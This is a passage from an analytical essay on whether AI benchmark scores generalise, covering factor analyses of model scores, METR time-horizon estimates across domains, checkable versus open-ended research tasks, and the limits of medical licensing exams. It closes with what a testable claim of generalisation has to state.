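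Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The factor $f_i$ is the model's general level, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test $j$ depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck and skills that only this test requires. If the factor also has a variance of 1, it explains a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variance in scores on test $j$, and tests $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. For example, if $\lambda_j = 0.9$ and $\lambda_k = 0.8$, the factor explains 81% of the variance on test $j$ and 64% on test $k$, and the correlation is 0.72.

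Two tests of mathematics should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other things. Psychologists call the agreement between similar tests convergent validity, and the weaker correlation with different tests discriminant validity. If a mathematics test correlated as well with a law test as with another mathematics test, the tests might only be measuring how big the models are.

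Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in their scores. The remaining 15% still matters to anyone choosing a model. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained variance leaves a standard deviation of about 8 points, so two models at the same general level could easily differ by 10 points on that test.

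One factor may not be enough to describe scores on more varied tests. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than one.

A single strong factor does not necessarily reflect a general ability to reason. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few base models, so 1,232 entries provide far fewer than 1,232 independent cases. The 50 versions of one word problem in *GSM-Symbolic* were not independent either. Leaderboard samples also mix very small models with much larger ones, and larger models usually do better at everything, which is enough to produce high correlations between tasks. Among models of similar strength, the correlation can disappear, as it did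 between hard mathematics and the easy problem about Alice's friends.

Shared training methods are harder to rule out. If richer developers buy more data in every subject, scores will rise together even without a common mechanism inside the models. Researchers could check this by testing whether the factor still appears among models trained with the same amount of computing power but on different subjects. Both studies also predate reasoning models, so their figures may not describe current models.

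### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers find out how long experts need for each task and then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

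$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is the time people need, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's original tasks gave an average $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often on much shorter tasks.

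The original tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours, were all in software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing scores on nine other benchmarks to see whether the trend was limited to software. In programming, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

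A model's horizon in mathematics was a poor predictor of its horizon in using websites, though the rate of improvement in one predicted the rate in the other fairly well. Inaccurate mouse clicks, rather than poor reasoning, may explain the difference in horizons. In one computer-use benchmark, the designers attributed 75% of failures to such clicks.

In some domains the measure didn't work. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, and the price of a freelance programming job didn't predict whether o1 could do it. METR also had to estimate how long people would take on many of the tasks. It expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and notes that benchmarks hardly test the main skills of managers and nurses.

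Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's horizon estimates with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Horizons on METR's tasks, which are still largely about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the best models' progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks.

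A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

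### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing code that works, and tasks that can't be checked so quickly, such as choosing a good research direction. Training gives a reason to expect this gap, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check.

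METR's update included tasks whose results people had to judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

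These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. METR rated the test designs of models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". That is progress, though a design can pass the bar and still not be worth using. The ratings aren't on a scale of hours, so they can't show whether this progress is faster or slower than a doubling every 3.6 months. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

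Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) gives a more precise measure by separating judgement from execution. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a person decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same coding agent carried them out. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

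This counts against the idea that models can only do what a program can check step by step. But efficiency is a number, so the researchers must have had a way to measure how good each result was. The tasks were open-ended in which experiments to run, but less so in what counted as success. METR's test designs were open-ended in both respects, which may be why models did worse on them. Researchers could test this by having models choose the research question as well, and having experts rate the proposals without knowing which came from models.

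Reports from inside AI companies also show uneven performance, though it doesn't closely match the division between checkable and open-ended work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities and judged the results. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the company's success rates by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. Programming is supposed to be checkable work, so something else must also make tasks hard, perhaps the size of the existing code or how much the agent has to know about it.

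In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between tests and real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict, which is some evidence that the gap is growing.

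The exact ratios are less reliable, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability and employees don't give agents a random sample of their work. Engineers who do the easy jobs themselves, or leave out much of the background when they hand over a job, will make the agents look worse. METR could narrow the uncertainty by timing people and models on the same sample of real jobs with the same instructions.

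### Medical exams and patients

In medicine, it matters whether success on a test predicts success in real work. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, finds that researchers mostly report accuracy on questions from sources such as the licensing exams of the United States, China, Taiwan and India, and that very few study how the models reach their answers.

Doctors spend years with patients under supervision before they qualify, so a licensing exam doesn't need to test whether they can take a history or notice that someone looks ill. A model that passes the same exam has had no such supervised practice.

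The questions also supply much of what a clinician would have to find out. One of the review's examples is a patient with raised pressure in the skull, blurred vision and nausea, whose CT scan shows no bleeding or swelling. In a clinic, someone would have had to ask about the patient's eyesight, decide that a scan was worthwhile and interpret it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inference of pre-eclampsia likewise started from signs picked out in the prompt. The inference is evidence of diagnostic reasoning from given facts, but hardly any evidence that the model would have found those facts itself.

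The review recommends that medical LLMs show their reasoning, so that clinicians can spot where a model disagrees with them and why. This would help only if the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer, which it often doesn't. A trial would be more informative if the model questioned patients who described their symptoms in their own words, and doctors saw similar patients for comparison. The researchers would need to count missed emergencies separately, since an exam gives the same mark for recognising a heart attack as for recognising a rash.

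### What a claim of generalisation has to state

*TheoPhysEval* can support a claim such as "With web search and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra solves about 98% of theoretical physics calculations that have a definite answer and take an expert up to about a day." Someone could test that claim and find it false, whereas the claim that GPT-6 Astra can reason about physics is too vague to test.

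Researchers should first state the population of tasks, meaning all the problems their claim covers, and how they sampled from it. The problems in *TheoPhysEval* aren't a random sample of what physicists do, and the population doesn't include choosing what to calculate.

Test conditions can change a score a great deal, as the choice of harness did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The claim should also include how many attempts the model had, how much it could write and whether anyone checked its work while it worked on the task.

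It also needs the exact model version, because a newer model may succeed where an older one failed, or may do worse at some tasks after training on others.

Finally, the claim should include an error rate and its uncertainty, which is large after a single run on 50 problems. For work that depends on many answers in a row, the chance that all of them are right and any pattern in the errors matter more than the average accuracy. If the errors all come from reading diagrams, for example, a user can avoid diagrams. To extend the claim to experimental physics or nursing, researchers would have to test the model on a sample of tasks from those fields.
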